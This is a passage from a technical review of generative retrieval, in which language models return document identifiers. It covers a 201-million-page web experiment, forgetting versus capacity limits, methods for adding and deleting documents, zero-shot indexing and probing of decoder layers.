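Here $\mathcal{L}(q,d)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the identifier of document $d$, $d^+$ is the correct document and $d^-$ are randomly chosen wrong ones. If $\mathcal{L}$ is 2 for the correct document and 6 for each of 100 wrong ones, the loss is −ln(600/602), or 0.0033. If the model assigns the correct document a lower probability, so that $\mathcal{L}(q,d^+)$ rises to 3, the loss rises to 0.0050.

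For n-grams, the loss fell with the number of parameters P along a power law:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CGL}}(P) = \left(\frac{\gamma}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \lambda$$

The constant λ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became. The fit was nearly perfect for both families of models, but for LLaMA this is weak evidence that the curve is right, because the curve has three adjustable constants and there were only three models. The gains were small. On the fitted LLaMA curve, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 2%.

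Larger models were not consistently better with code sequences. Cai and colleagues suspect the models were trained too little, since the codes are new tokens that initially mean nothing to the language model, and each model went through the data only once. More training data did improve performance for both designs.

The n-gram result is weak evidence of how large a collection the weights can hold, because systems like MINDER keep the text outside the model in an FM-index. A larger model gets better at predicting phrases that a relevant passage contains. Only the code sequences require the model to learn which document has which identifier, and the study found no trend with size for those.

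Cai and colleagues also varied the beam size in the n-gram design from 1 to 100. Both models tested found more relevant documents with wider beams. A small T5 did better than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA when computation per query was low, but LLaMA did better when it was higher.

### 201 million web pages

The largest test on individual web pages is from October 2026. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters to return any of 201 million pages. (Generative systems for videos have had up to about a billion targets.)

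Their system answers navigational queries, in which the searcher wants one particular page. For example, someone who types "nyt connections" wants the puzzle at nytimes.com/games/connections. In an informational query, the searcher wants content on some topic, which many pages might supply.

Xu and colleagues define a query's target as the page that received the most clicks for it in a given month. They count the query as navigational if the target received at least ten clicks and at least half of the query's total. In their data, the puzzle received 74% of the clicks for "connections", 66% for "nyt connections" and 49% for "connections game". If a month's clicks followed these shares, the first two queries would be navigational and the third would not.

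The training data come from a private log of clicks up to the end of August 2026, with 1.13 billion pairs of a query and a page that people clicked for it. Each page has a unique semantic identifier of two codes, each a number from 0 to 65,535. The model mostly trains on queries and learns to write the two codes of the clicked page. Queries come up in proportion to the square root of their clicks, so a query with 100 times as many clicks as another comes up ten times as often. Some pages also have indexing examples, whose input is the page's address with up to five queries that led to it. The training data contain no text from the pages themselves.

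This training took about 1,000 hours of computing on H200 chips. Xu and colleagues then tested the model on 50,000 random clicks from September, the month after the training data end. Of these clicks, 40.4% were on navigational queries. The score is how often the target came first, which is Hits@1 with each query weighted by its traffic. The target was among the 201 million pages for 79.2% of the navigational traffic, so no system limited to these pages could score higher than 79.2% on that traffic.

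### What the model got right

The table divides the traffic by what the training data contain. In "seen" traffic, the query and its target occur together in the training data. The next two columns cover queries that don't occur in the training data. A page is "familiar" if at least 11 training queries led to it and "rarely clicked" if one to ten did. The traffic left out mostly goes to pages outside the collection.

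| System | All | Seen | New query, familiar page | New query, rarely clicked page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of navigational traffic | 100% | 62.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Generative model | 59.6 | 88.2 | 30.9 | 14.3 |
| Dense retriever | 24.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Dense retriever with click prior | 46.5 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| BM25 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 25.5 |
| Click table | 58.9 | 93.4 | 0 | 0 |

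The click prior corrects for the fact that vector similarity does not measure which page people usually want. Without it, the dense retriever ranked the French Canadian version of the site above chatgpt.com for the query "chatgpt". The prior adds $0.04 \log_{10}(1+n)$ to the similarity score of a page with n clicks, so a page with a million clicks gains 0.24 and one with a thousand gains 0.12. This nearly doubles the dense retriever's overall score but harms the results for rarely clicked pages. The 46.5% and the 24.3% therefore come from two different dense systems, and neither achieves both.

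The generative model leads the stronger dense system by 13 points. Multiplying the differences in the table by the shares of traffic shows that about 12 of these points come from seen queries. On those queries, the model does worse than a click table, which looks up the page people clicked for the same query before. Xu and colleagues therefore call the model a "lossy copy" of the click table on this traffic. Across all navigational traffic, the model is less than a point ahead of the click table.

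It is more useful to compare the systems when the click table answers first and each handles only the remaining queries. The combined score is then 62.5% with the generative model and 61.8% with the dense retriever. Choosing between the two for each remaining query, based on the generative model's confidence and how familiar its first result is, gives 63.1%.

The difference between familiar and rarely clicked pages is more informative than the overall score. Xu and colleagues put the boundary at 11 training queries because that is where the generative model overtakes the dense one, which makes the contrast as sharp as possible. But a finer breakdown gives the same picture:

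| Training queries for the target page | Generative model | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 2–3 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| 4–10 | 16.2 | 27.5 |
| 11–50 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| More than 50 | 35.3 | 14.5 |

The generative model steadily improves on a page as more training queries lead to it. The dense retriever improves at first and then gets worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to keywords that pages with many queries share with many other pages. A separate test on 12,967 queries that they withheld from training had the same outcome. The generative model scored 49.5% on familiar pages and the dense retriever scored 19.5%. On rarely clicked pages, they scored 14.3% and 21.8%, respectively.

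Six commercial language models answered a sample of 5,000 of these queries without web access. The best, GPT-6 Astra, named the right page first for 37.5%, compared with 59.8% for the generative model on the same sample. GPT-6 Astra named the right site for 52.4%, so it often identified the site but not the page. These models had no click data, so the comparison measures the value of training on clicks as much as the value of generating identifiers.

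Some features of the study favour the generative model. The dense retriever is an off-the-shelf network followed by two small trained layers, and its training used about 2% as much computation as the generative model's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully training a dense model might narrow the gap. Weighting by traffic also matters, because 1.6% of the navigational queries account for 56% of the traffic. When every query counts once, the generative model scores 22.0%, BM25 18.0% and the dense retriever 15.0%. On a public set of older navigational queries from Bing, the dense retriever with click prior scores 21.0% and the generative model 16.2%.

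The generative model needs far less memory when answering queries, about 10 gigabytes compared with 412 gigabytes for the dense retriever's exact index. Compressed indexes fit in 6 to 13 gigabytes, but they don't always return the closest vector.

### More pages to choose from, and more pages to learn

Xu and colleagues tested how much the number of candidates matters by limiting both systems to random subsets of the 201 million pages. Every subset included all the targets in the full collection, along with other popular pages from the same sites.

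| System | 2 million pages | 201 million pages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | 64.2 | 59.6 | 4.7 |
| Dense retriever | 47.0 | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| Dense retriever with click prior | 56.5 | 46.5 | 10.0 |

(The losses come from unrounded scores.)

For a dense retriever, every added page is another vector that might happen to lie close to the query's. The generative model has learned to give most of the probability to the pages people click, so most added pages get very little. Adding the click prior to the dense retriever has a similar effect and cuts its loss by more than half.

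Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern with far fewer documents. As they added candidates on MS MARCO, Hits@1 fell by 2.7 points for a generative model and by 9.1 for a dense one, though the dense model still led at the end, 48.4% to 39.6%. The smallest collection had as many documents as were used in training, so the added documents were new to the models. A generative model hasn't been trained to generate their identifiers, which keeps them from displacing correct results but also makes them hard to retrieve. The figures for Natural Questions need caution, because the paper lists an MRR@10 of 86.7 and a Hits@10 of 82.5 for the generative model, and MRR@10 can't exceed Hits@10.

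The same model, trained on all 201 million pages, produced every score, so the 4.7 points don't show how much performance falls when a model has to learn more pages. To measure that, Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 2, 8 and 32 million pages. Each page had two training queries, and the model trained on each query exactly twice. The table gives Hits@1 on the same 20,000 training queries and, in the last column, on 4,000 queries withheld from training.

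| Parameters | 2 million pages | 8 million | 32 million | 32 million, withheld queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 40.2 | 31.1 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 50.0 | 37.7 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| 4 billion | 78.9 | 64.0 | 37.9 | 20.6 |
| 8 billion | 87.1 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 21.5 |
| 14 billion | 93.7 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 22.1 |

By this measure, the 4-billion-parameter model lost half its accuracy when the collection grew from 2 to 32 million pages. A larger model can offset this loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did about as well on 32 million pages as the 1.7-billion-parameter model did on 8 million. Across the whole table, four times as many pages require about 2.5 times as many parameters for the same accuracy. The 2023 study found a decline at the largest model size. Xu and colleagues found none, but they can't say which of the many differences between the two studies explains this.

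A larger model helps much less with queries withheld from training. Between the smallest and the largest model, accuracy on 32 million pages more than tripled for queries used in training but rose by only four points for withheld ones.

### Running out of room or practice

There are two possible reasons why a model of a given size handles fewer pages well. Its parameters may have no room for more pairs of queries and pages. This would be a capacity limit, which calls for a larger model. Or the model may train on each pair too rarely, or too long before the end of training, to retain it. This would be an exposure limit (an exposure is one occurrence of a pair in training), which calls for a different training schedule.

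A model forgets a pair when later training changes the weights that stored it. How far each step moves the weights depends on the learning rate, which changes in the course of training. Xu and colleagues therefore add up the learning rates of all the steps after an exposure at step t:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \eta_s$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step s and T is the last step. In one training round, the model still returned a page among its first ten results if Λ, counted from the pair's last exposure, was below about 0.29. It had lost about half of the pairs at 0.42 and nearly all of them above 0.56. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, Λ reaches 0.42 after 4,200 steps. The training rounds on 201 million pages each had more than 20,000 steps, so the model retained almost nothing from a single exposure early in a round.

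How well the model retains a pair depends on the learning rates of the steps that follow, not just their number. Some pairs in a later round were followed by 5,900 steps, but the learning rates were so low that Λ was only about 0.30, and the model retained these pairs just as well as those it trained on later. The learning rate must also be high enough when the model trains on a pair. Two versions of the final training round used the same examples in the same order. For certain pairs early in the final phase, Λ was about equal in both versions, but one trained on them at 79% of the peak rate and the other at 35%. The first gained 6.2 points on these pairs and the second gained 0.3.

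Training on more pages takes longer and so causes more forgetting, which means that simply comparing small and large collections can't separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues separated them by comparing pairs from the 8-million-page and 32-million-page runs that were followed by the same amount of training. They looked only at the first code of the identifier because it is always one of the same 65,536 numbers, whereas the second code has to distinguish more pages as the collection grows.

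Learning was measured in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which training raised the probability of the correct code. A gain of one nat makes the correct code about 2.7 times as likely. Without matching, the models learned between 0.09 and 0.67 nats less per pair with 32 million pages than with the smaller collection. With matching, they learned 0.12 nats more on average. If the models had been running out of capacity, they should still have learned less with the larger collection. This comparison uses only 553 matched pairs from the larger run, but the result was similar for all five model sizes.

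Much of the fall in accuracy in the table of model sizes occurs because more pages share a first code as the collection grows. On average, about 30 pages share a first code in a collection of 2 million, compared with about 490 in a collection of 32 million. This makes the right second code harder to choose, even without any forgetting.

### How much the weights hold

The finished model also seems to be far from full. Xu and colleagues estimated how much information training had added to it, using pairs whose query sends at least half its clicks to one page. Naming one of 201 million pages from scratch takes 27.6 bits, but a model that knows the task and has not trained on a pair can already make a reasonable guess. They therefore counted only the improvement over such a model, which averaged 6.9 bits per pair. About 420 million pairs qualify, and the model has 4.36 billion parameters:

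$$\frac{6.9 \times 420 \text{ million}}{4.36 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.66 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

Published estimates of how much a language model can store range from about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts repeated 1,000 times to 3.6 for random sequences. However, the figure of 0.66 bits excludes everything the model learned from other kinds of pairs, and limits for random sequences may not apply to identifiers.

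In a more direct test, Xu and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 32 million pages with 16 exposures per pair instead of two. The information stored rose from 0.19 to 0.69 bits per parameter, so the model had been far below its capacity at two exposures. Its accuracy on the trained queries rose from 20.5% to 67.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model, trained with two exposures for the same 14.4 hours, scored 64.3%.

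Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure limits the model more than capacity does. Their evidence supports this for collections of up to 32 million pages. They tested more exposures only on the smallest model, and they don't rule out a capacity limit for larger collections. Their projection that 13 billion parameters would be enough for a billion pages extrapolates from a single model.

### Repeated and varied queries

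Repetition improved the small model's memory for its training queries, but its accuracy on withheld queries fell from 17.9% with two exposures to 14.5% with 16. That was barely above the 13.7% of a model that had not trained on these pages. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had matched the small model on trained queries, scored 22.1% on the withheld ones.

Repeating the same queries caused the problem. Xu and colleagues took the 3.8 million pages that had at least 16 training queries and gave each page 16 exposures. One run used two queries per page, repeated eight times each, while the other used 16 different queries per page, once each.

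| Training | The two repeated queries | Withheld queries | Withheld queries unlike any training query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these pages | 8.2 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| Two queries, eight times each | 79.3 | 18.6 | 6.8 |
| Sixteen queries, once each | 24.5 | 30.6 | 14.0 |

The model with varied training did much worse on the two queries repeated in the other model's training, but much better on new ones. Most of this gain came from new queries that resembled one of the 16. It also did twice as well as the other model on new queries that resembled none of the 16, so it had learned more about the page than a list of queries.

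Rarely clicked pages are difficult because they have few training queries, and repeating those queries doesn't add variety. When Xu and colleagues expanded the collection from 100 million to 201 million pages, the added pages had a median of two training queries, compared with 98 for the earlier ones. The model ranked the target page first for 78.0% of the traffic to the earlier pages and 26.9% of the traffic to the added ones.

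The experiment also fits Pradeep and colleagues' earlier finding that keeping all 100 synthetic queries worked better than selecting the best. The number of times each query appeared in training may also explain some of the collapse at 8.8 million passages. Pradeep and colleagues processed 512 examples per step, for a million steps on 100,000 passages and at most nine million steps on the full collection. With 40 queries per passage, each query appeared about 128 times in the small collection and at most 13 times in the large one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and 13 exposures are many by the standards of the web experiment. Pradeep and colleagues also say they trained their models until the scores stopped improving or they reached the maximum number of steps.

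### Queries that ask for content

Xu and colleagues scored the web model only on navigational queries, which made up 40.4% of the sampled clicks, so there is no comparable result for informational queries. There is little reason to expect the result to carry over. A navigational query has one right answer, and past clicks usually reveal it. Someone who asks how a medicine interacts with alcohol may need a paragraph in the middle of a page that nobody has reached with that question before. The model never trained on that paragraph, so it could find the page only if other queries had led there. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and say that a search engine that also serves informational queries still needs its dense index.

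The forgetting experiments may apply more widely, since they concern how a network retains any association between a text and an identifier. But if synthetic queries replace clicks, a model has to write varied questions about everything someone might look for in a document, and the network has to see each question repeatedly in training.

For questions about content, the evidence for using model weights as the index therefore stops at the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, less than a twentieth of the number of pages in the web experiment. The order of the systems there may not hold for larger collections. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares ways of supplying a language model with text from a company's documents, using the same 500 questions as the collection grows to 511,959 documents. The best method depended on the size of the collection, and the gap between methods reached nearly 20 points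 at full size. A similar test for generative retrieval would need a model trained on what the pages contain. Xu and colleagues say they have not yet tried making indexing examples from page titles or content.

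## Adding, removing and encountering new documents

A dense retriever adds a document by computing and storing one vector, and deletes it by erasing that vector. Neither step affects any other document.

A DSI model has to train on a new document before it can return it, and this training changes weights that the model uses to retrieve older documents. Researchers call the resulting decline in retrieving older documents catastrophic forgetting. Xu and colleagues saw similar forgetting within a single training run.

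### Rehearsing old documents

Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *DSI++*, trained a small T5 with one token per document on 50,000 Wikipedia articles, then added another 10,000. The table gives Hits@1 after several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | |
| Text of new articles | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Text of all articles | 28.9 | 34.0 |
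| Text of all, synthetic queries for old | 26.0 | 8.6 |
| Text of all, synthetic queries for new | 7.0 | 57.7 |
| Text of all, synthetic queries for all | 18.4 | 48.5 |
| Retraining from scratch | 35.9 | 32.9 |

One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes examples from old documents into the new training. A question-writing model generates the examples, so the system needs no stored user queries. The questions have to cover both old and new documents, because when the retrieval model practised questions about only one group, it did badly on questions about the other.

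After this first addition, the model retrieved old articles less accurately when it had rehearsed with questions for all articles than when it had trained on text alone. Rehearsal worked better over five successive additions, as the model trained on text alone gradually forgot the retrieval task. The five additions took about 300,000 updates, compared with 1.75 million for retraining each time. Mehta and colleagues also made the initial memorisation more stable by using an optimiser that favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in error.

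Rehearsal worked less well on a large collection. After training on 8 million MS MARCO passages, the model had a Hits@1 of 16.3%. Adding 842,000 passages reduced this to 0.1% without rehearsal and 7.3% with it. The experiments covered only new and distinct documents. Mehta and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable when a new document contradicts or modifies an old one.

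### Solving for one new vector

Kishore, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *IncDSI*, avoided most of this training by using atomic identifiers, so that a new document needs only one more vector in the output layer. Their method freezes everything else and looks for a vector v that meets two conditions:

$$\bar q^\top v > \max_j \bar q^\top v_j, \qquad \bar z_j^\top v < \bar z_j^\top v_j \;\text{ for every old document } j$$

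Here $\bar q$ is the average vector of the new document's questions, $\bar z_j$ is the same average for old document j, and $v_j$ is that old document's output vector. The new document must score higher than every old document on its own questions, and lower than each old document on that document's questions.

In the earlier example, the output vectors were (1.5, 0.5) for document 41, (−0.5, 2) for 47 and (0, −1) for 82. If their average questions are (2, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, −2), and a new document's average question is (−2, 1), document 47 scores highest among the old documents on the new question, with 3. With the vector (−2, 0.5), the new document scores 4.5 and wins. On the old documents' questions it scores −3.5, 1 and 1, below the correct documents' scores of 3.5, 4 and 2. In practice, IncDSI chooses the vector by minimising penalties for violating the conditions, with a safety margin.

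On Natural Questions, IncDSI added 1,000 documents in about 16 seconds and reached 62.0% Hits@1 on them. Continued training on old and new documents took 2 hours and 17 minutes and reached 63.4%. The published scores for these documents are all consistent with a test set of only 71 questions, in which case the difference would be one question. When 100 or more documents were added, a dense retriever that simply encoded them never exceeded 48.0%.

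The method doesn't work for identifiers made of several shared codes, because there is no separate vector to add. Accuracy on the original documents also declines slowly, and Kishore and colleagues expect the model to need retraining eventually.

### Editing the weights

In *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied identifiers with several codes and first looked for the part of the model that fails on new documents. The encoder, which reads the query, placed new documents close to similar old ones. The decoder got each of the three codes right about 40% of the time, but the complete identifier was among the first ten results for only 17.3% of questions.

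Their method, DOME, therefore edits five decoder layers. Each layer contains a matrix W that turns an input vector (a key) into an output vector (a value). DOME works out which values would produce the new documents' codes, then looks for a change Δ to the matrix:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$$

$K_1$ holds the keys for the new documents, $V_1$ holds the values those keys should produce, and $K_0$ holds keys from old documents. The first term fits the new associations, and the second penalises any change to the old ones.

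When a tenth of the Natural Questions documents were new, DOME reached 68.6% Recall@1 on them, compared with 67.4% for DSI++ and 69.3% for retraining. DOME's Recall@1 on the old documents fell only from 69.6% to 69.2%. It took 2.14 seconds per document, compared with 3.54 for DSI++. Without any update, a DSI model scored 7.1% on the new documents, while a dense retriever scored 64.7% with no further training. These results come from one round of additions, so they don't show how errors build up over many rounds.

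### Adding a memory

In *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026) started with half of the collection and added another tenth in each of five rounds. In each round, the model first trains on the new batch in the usual way, which causes forgetting. The system then freezes the model and trains only an attached memory, a table of 160,000 vectors for MS MARCO and about 56,000 for Natural Questions.

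At each step of writing a docid, the system finds the memory rows that best match the decoder's hidden state and combines them into a correction b. The score of each valid next token τ rises by the dot product of b and that token's output vector. Each round may change only 10,000 rows. The tenth of the rows that earlier queries used most are off limits. The system ranks the others by how often current queries use them, multiplied by

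$$\ln \frac{Z+1}{a_n+1}$$

where Z is the number of earlier queries and $a_n$ is how many of them used row n. With 1,000 earlier queries, this factor is 4.5 for a row that ten of them used and 0.7 for a row that 500 used.

The table shows how much MRR@10 on each earlier batch changed, on average, from just after the model learned that batch to the end. It also shows the final average MRR@10 over all batches.

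| System | Change, MS MARCO | Change, NQ | Final, MS MARCO | Final, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, no memory | −55.7 | −36.0 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Codes, with memory | −22.6 | −14.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| Titles and URLs, no memory | −38.4 | −25.9 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| Titles and URLs, with memory | −15.4 | −9.2 | 37.3 | 42.3 |
| DSI++ | −32.5 | −28.7 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Dense retriever | −4.6 | −4.0 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
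| BM25 | −5.1 | −4.5 | 30.4 | 44.9 |

The best version with a memory performs slightly better than the dense retriever, an older design, although it still forgets two to three times as much. Surprisingly, the memory helps with old documents even though it is trained only on the new batch. Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke think it does this by recalibrating the scores. If they are right, the first stage of training had masked many of the old associations rather than erased them.

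### Freezing the model

Adding documents creates more competition for the old ones, which could also lower their scores. To test this, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke froze the original model and roughly doubled the number of valid identifiers. Hit@10 on the original questions fell by at most three points, so the weight updates cause most of the forgetting.

A frozen model, however, has to generate identifiers it was never trained to generate. Even when its choices were limited to one batch of new documents, its average Hit@10 on MS MARCO was 5.6% with codes and 14.5% with titles and URLs.

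Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared many systems under these conditions in *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora* (2025). They trained each system on half of a collection, then added the rest in five batches without further training. New documents got identifiers by the same rules as the old ones. The table gives Hit@10 for the initial half before any additions, and the average Hit@10 for new batches as they arrived.

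| System | Identifier | NQ, initial | NQ, new | MS MARCO, initial | MS MARCO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSI | Clustering codes | 71.8 | 20.9 | 60.5 | 18.4 |
| Neural Corpus Indexer | Clustering codes | 87.1 | 40.3 | 70.2 | 36.0 |
| Ultron-PQ | Product quantisation | 79.5 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Ultron-URL | URL | 81.6 | 54.3 | 62.6 | 36.7 |
| SEAL | N-grams | 80.9 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 58.6 |
| LTRGR | Several kinds of text | 86.2 | 79.9 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
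| BM25 | | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Dense retriever | | 82.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 64.0 |

LTRGR is a system like MINDER with extra training for ranking. Among the generative systems, LTRGR and SEAL performed best on new documents. Both beat the dense retriever on Natural Questions but did worse than BM25 on MS MARCO.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that systems with numeric codes return too many old documents. Their bias index is (R − E)/(K − E), where R is the number of old documents among the first K results and E is the number expected from their share of the collection. If half the collection is old and seven of the first ten results are old, the index is (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

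They give three reasons why n-grams do better. N-grams resemble the text the language model learned from, can describe any detail of a document, and use far more different words than titles do. Familiar words alone are not enough, because titles also use them and did worse in a separate comparison. Hit@10 on the last batch was 60.7% with n-grams, 30.8% with titles and 16.8% with URLs.

SEAL and MINDER also have a simpler advantage on new documents. Adding a document to their FM-index immediately makes all its phrases available to the model, which can generate one without having been trained on the document. Much of their advantage therefore comes from the index rather than the model's weights. Accordingly, further training raised SEAL's Hit@10 on the last batch by less than a point, while DSI's rose from 20.5% to 64.4%.

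Papers disagree widely about how badly codes do on unseen documents. *Computed, not Memorized* reports a Hit@10 of 0.45% for Ultron-PQ on Natural Questions, while another study reports 54.2%. The two studies split the collection differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a gap. Both found that n-grams transfer better than codes.

*Computed, not Memorized* also proposes codes that do work for new documents. An encoder turns each document into a vector of 120 numbers and keeps only their signs, so the identifier is a string of 120 bits. For a query vector u and a document's bits b, each +1 or −1, the score is

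$$s(q,d) = b_d^\top u_q$$

The system is easy to extend because the bits that identify a new document come from its content and don't have to be learned. When 40% of the Natural Questions documents were unseen, the better version found 77.7% of them in the first ten results, compared with 50.3% for SEAL, 69.7% for BM25 and 83.8% for the dense retriever GTR. The system writes the bits in groups under a prefix tree, as in generative retrieval, but the score is the dot product of a query vector and a vector of only 15 bytes computed from the document, as in dense retrieval.

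### Deleting a document

The easiest way to delete a document from a generative retriever is to remove its docid from the prefix tree. This blocks the output but leaves the weights unchanged. In the three-document example, deleting docid 41 leaves only "7" as a continuation of "4". If the system rescales the probabilities, the song's score rises from 0.09 to about 0.9, and the system returns "Bad Guy" with high confidence for a question about a film villain. Wu, Yang and colleagues analysed this kind of error for unforeseen constraints. Anyone with the weights can also lift the restriction, and the model will generate "41" again.

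*(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) distinguishes between removing data from an index and machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never encountered certain data. For neural retrieval, *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (2024) requires that a removed document no longer count as relevant to any query and that the model otherwise perform like one retrained without that document. Because a gap in the results can draw attention to what is missing, the paper proposes filling the gap with a suitable substitute.

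Erasing a document's vector from a dense index doesn't remove every trace of it either if the encoder trained on that document. But a dense retriever can also index documents it never trained on, and erasing the vector is enough for those, whereas a DSI model has to train on every document. The experiments with DSI++, IncDSI, DOME and the memory head all concern additions, and Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke leave intentional forgetting to future work.

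### A collection the model has never seen

Moving to an entirely different collection is a separate problem from revising a familiar one. No old associations need protecting, but there may be no human questions to train on. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*, address this case. "Zero-shot" here means that the system needs no labelled questions for the new collection. It still trains a new retriever for each one:

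1. A language model with a billion parameters writes a docid of six to eight keywords for each document, such as "rna folding computational methods thermodynamic optimization".
2. A second model of the same size reads each document with a description of the search task and writes questions to match. It learned to do this from 69 tasks, including legal, medical and code search.
3. A model with 3 billion parameters trains on these questions and learns to write the docids.
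4. To answer a query, the system samples docids one after another, removing each from the prefix tree once it has been written. It starts with the most probable and gradually allows less probable ones. In a test on a few tasks, this raised Recall@100 to 82.4%, from 73.3% with beam search.

The ability to write useful questions and docids thus carries over to a new collection. Training the two writing models on more kinds of tasks raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 25.2% to 31.3%, compared with 28.6% for BM25.

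Sun and colleagues tested ZeroGR on 38 tasks from the MAIR benchmark and 11 from BEIR. The MAIR score is the share of queries whose first result is relevant, and the BEIR score is NDCG@10.

| System | MAIR | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.1 | 42.4 |
| ZeroGR, 3 billion parameters | 41.1 | 48.1 |
| BGE-Large, dense | 39.4 | 51.8 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model, dense | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| E5-Mistral, dense, 7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 55.7 |

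ZeroGR trails the best dense model by about six points on MAIR and eight on BEIR. Sun and colleagues attribute the BEIR gap partly to overlap between the benchmark and the dense models' training data. However, ZeroGR's question writer was also trained on data from several BEIR tasks, including FiQA, SciFact and NFCorpus, so overlap may have helped ZeroGR too.

The ZeroGR paper estimates that its method takes 1.8 hours to index 100,000 documents, compared with eight minutes for a dense model of the same size. ZeroGR then returns a single result faster, in 1.1 milliseconds compared with 2.8, but it slows down as it returns more results. The paper reports no tests on collections of more than a million documents.

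## Why an identifier is not an answer

For the question about the bad guy in Lord of the Rings, DSI writes "41". Someone still has to fetch document 41 and find Sauron in it. This suggests an argument that the collection's knowledge stays outside the model even when the index has moved into its weights:

1. Developers train a generative retriever to output document identifiers.
2. An identifier picks out a relevant document but doesn't contain its text.
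3. Answering a question requires the text.
4. The answering model can get the text only from a store outside the weights.

If somebody edits document 41 after training so that it names a different actor, the retriever still outputs "41", and whoever reads the document gives the new name. If somebody deletes the text but keeps the docid, the retriever still outputs "41", but there is no text to answer from. BM25 and dense retrieval depend on the stored text in the same way. This matters for generative retrieval because Metzler and colleagues wanted a single model that would also answer questions and summarise documents.

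### Does learning identifiers teach the content?

A model that learns to output the docid 58213 for Yanagimoto's biography might also learn some of what the biography says, but the training objective doesn't require it. The loss falls when the model gives the right docid a higher probability, so the model only has to learn what distinguishes this document from the others. If no other document mentions the Sōryū, the model can identify the biography by the ship's name alone.

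Good retrieval is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored what the documents say. Xu and colleagues' web model returns pages whose text it was never given. *Summarization-Based Document IDs for Generative Retrieval with Language Models* (2023) reports that adding random excerpts from the documents to synthetic queries did not improve results, so its indexing step uses only the queries.

Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, studied where such models store what they learn about a collection. They trained T5 models with one token per document. To test whether the encoder or the decoder matters more, they combined encoders from models that had never trained on ten particular documents with the decoder of a model that had trained on them. Over four sets of ten, the combined models still ranked the right document first in 31 of 40 cases.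 Even with an encoder that had no retrieval training, the right document still ranked first for most of the queries that the original model had answered correctly. The link between documents and docids therefore seems to be mainly in the decoder.

They then disabled parts of the decoder in two ways. The first replaced a component's output with its average over many queries, which removes whatever is specific to the current query. The second used the output of the same component in an ordinary T5, which removes whatever retrieval training added. The table shows the results of disabling the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each vector separately, in the model trained on NQ320K. Each figure is the share of previously correct queries for which the right document no longer ranked first.

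| Decoder layers | Average output | Output of an ordinary T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 3.4% | 14.6% |
| Middle 11 | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Last 6 | 71.5% | 92.7% |

The middle layers mostly bring in information from the query. When Reusch and Belinkov translated these layers' cross-attention outputs into the nearest words, the result was a kind of expanded query. For "who wrote the harry potter books", the words included "written", "books" and "authors". None of the published examples includes the answer to its query. The feed-forward parts of the last six layers then raise the scores of relevant docids, and the final layer lowers the scores of ordinary words so that the model outputs only docids. Reusch and Belinkov conclude that information specific to the collection is most probably in these last layers.

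They did not test whether those layers also hold facts from the documents. One could check this by training a small network to read answers from the layers' activations for some documents and testing it on others. The same test on a T5 that never trained on the collection would show how many of the answers come from pretraining, a language model's initial, general training on large amounts of text.

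Any stored content would also be of little use if the model could no longer write sentences. In *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?*, Fu, Katevas and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly training on docids damages this ability, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. For a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, perplexity rose from 32 to 6,956 within 25 updates on MS MARCO and ended at about 54,000. By then, the model's most likely next word matched the original model's only 0.13% of the time. Most of the damage came from changes in the relative probabilities of ordinary words, not from docids taking probability from them.

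Their remedy, SpeakGR, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Speak}}$$

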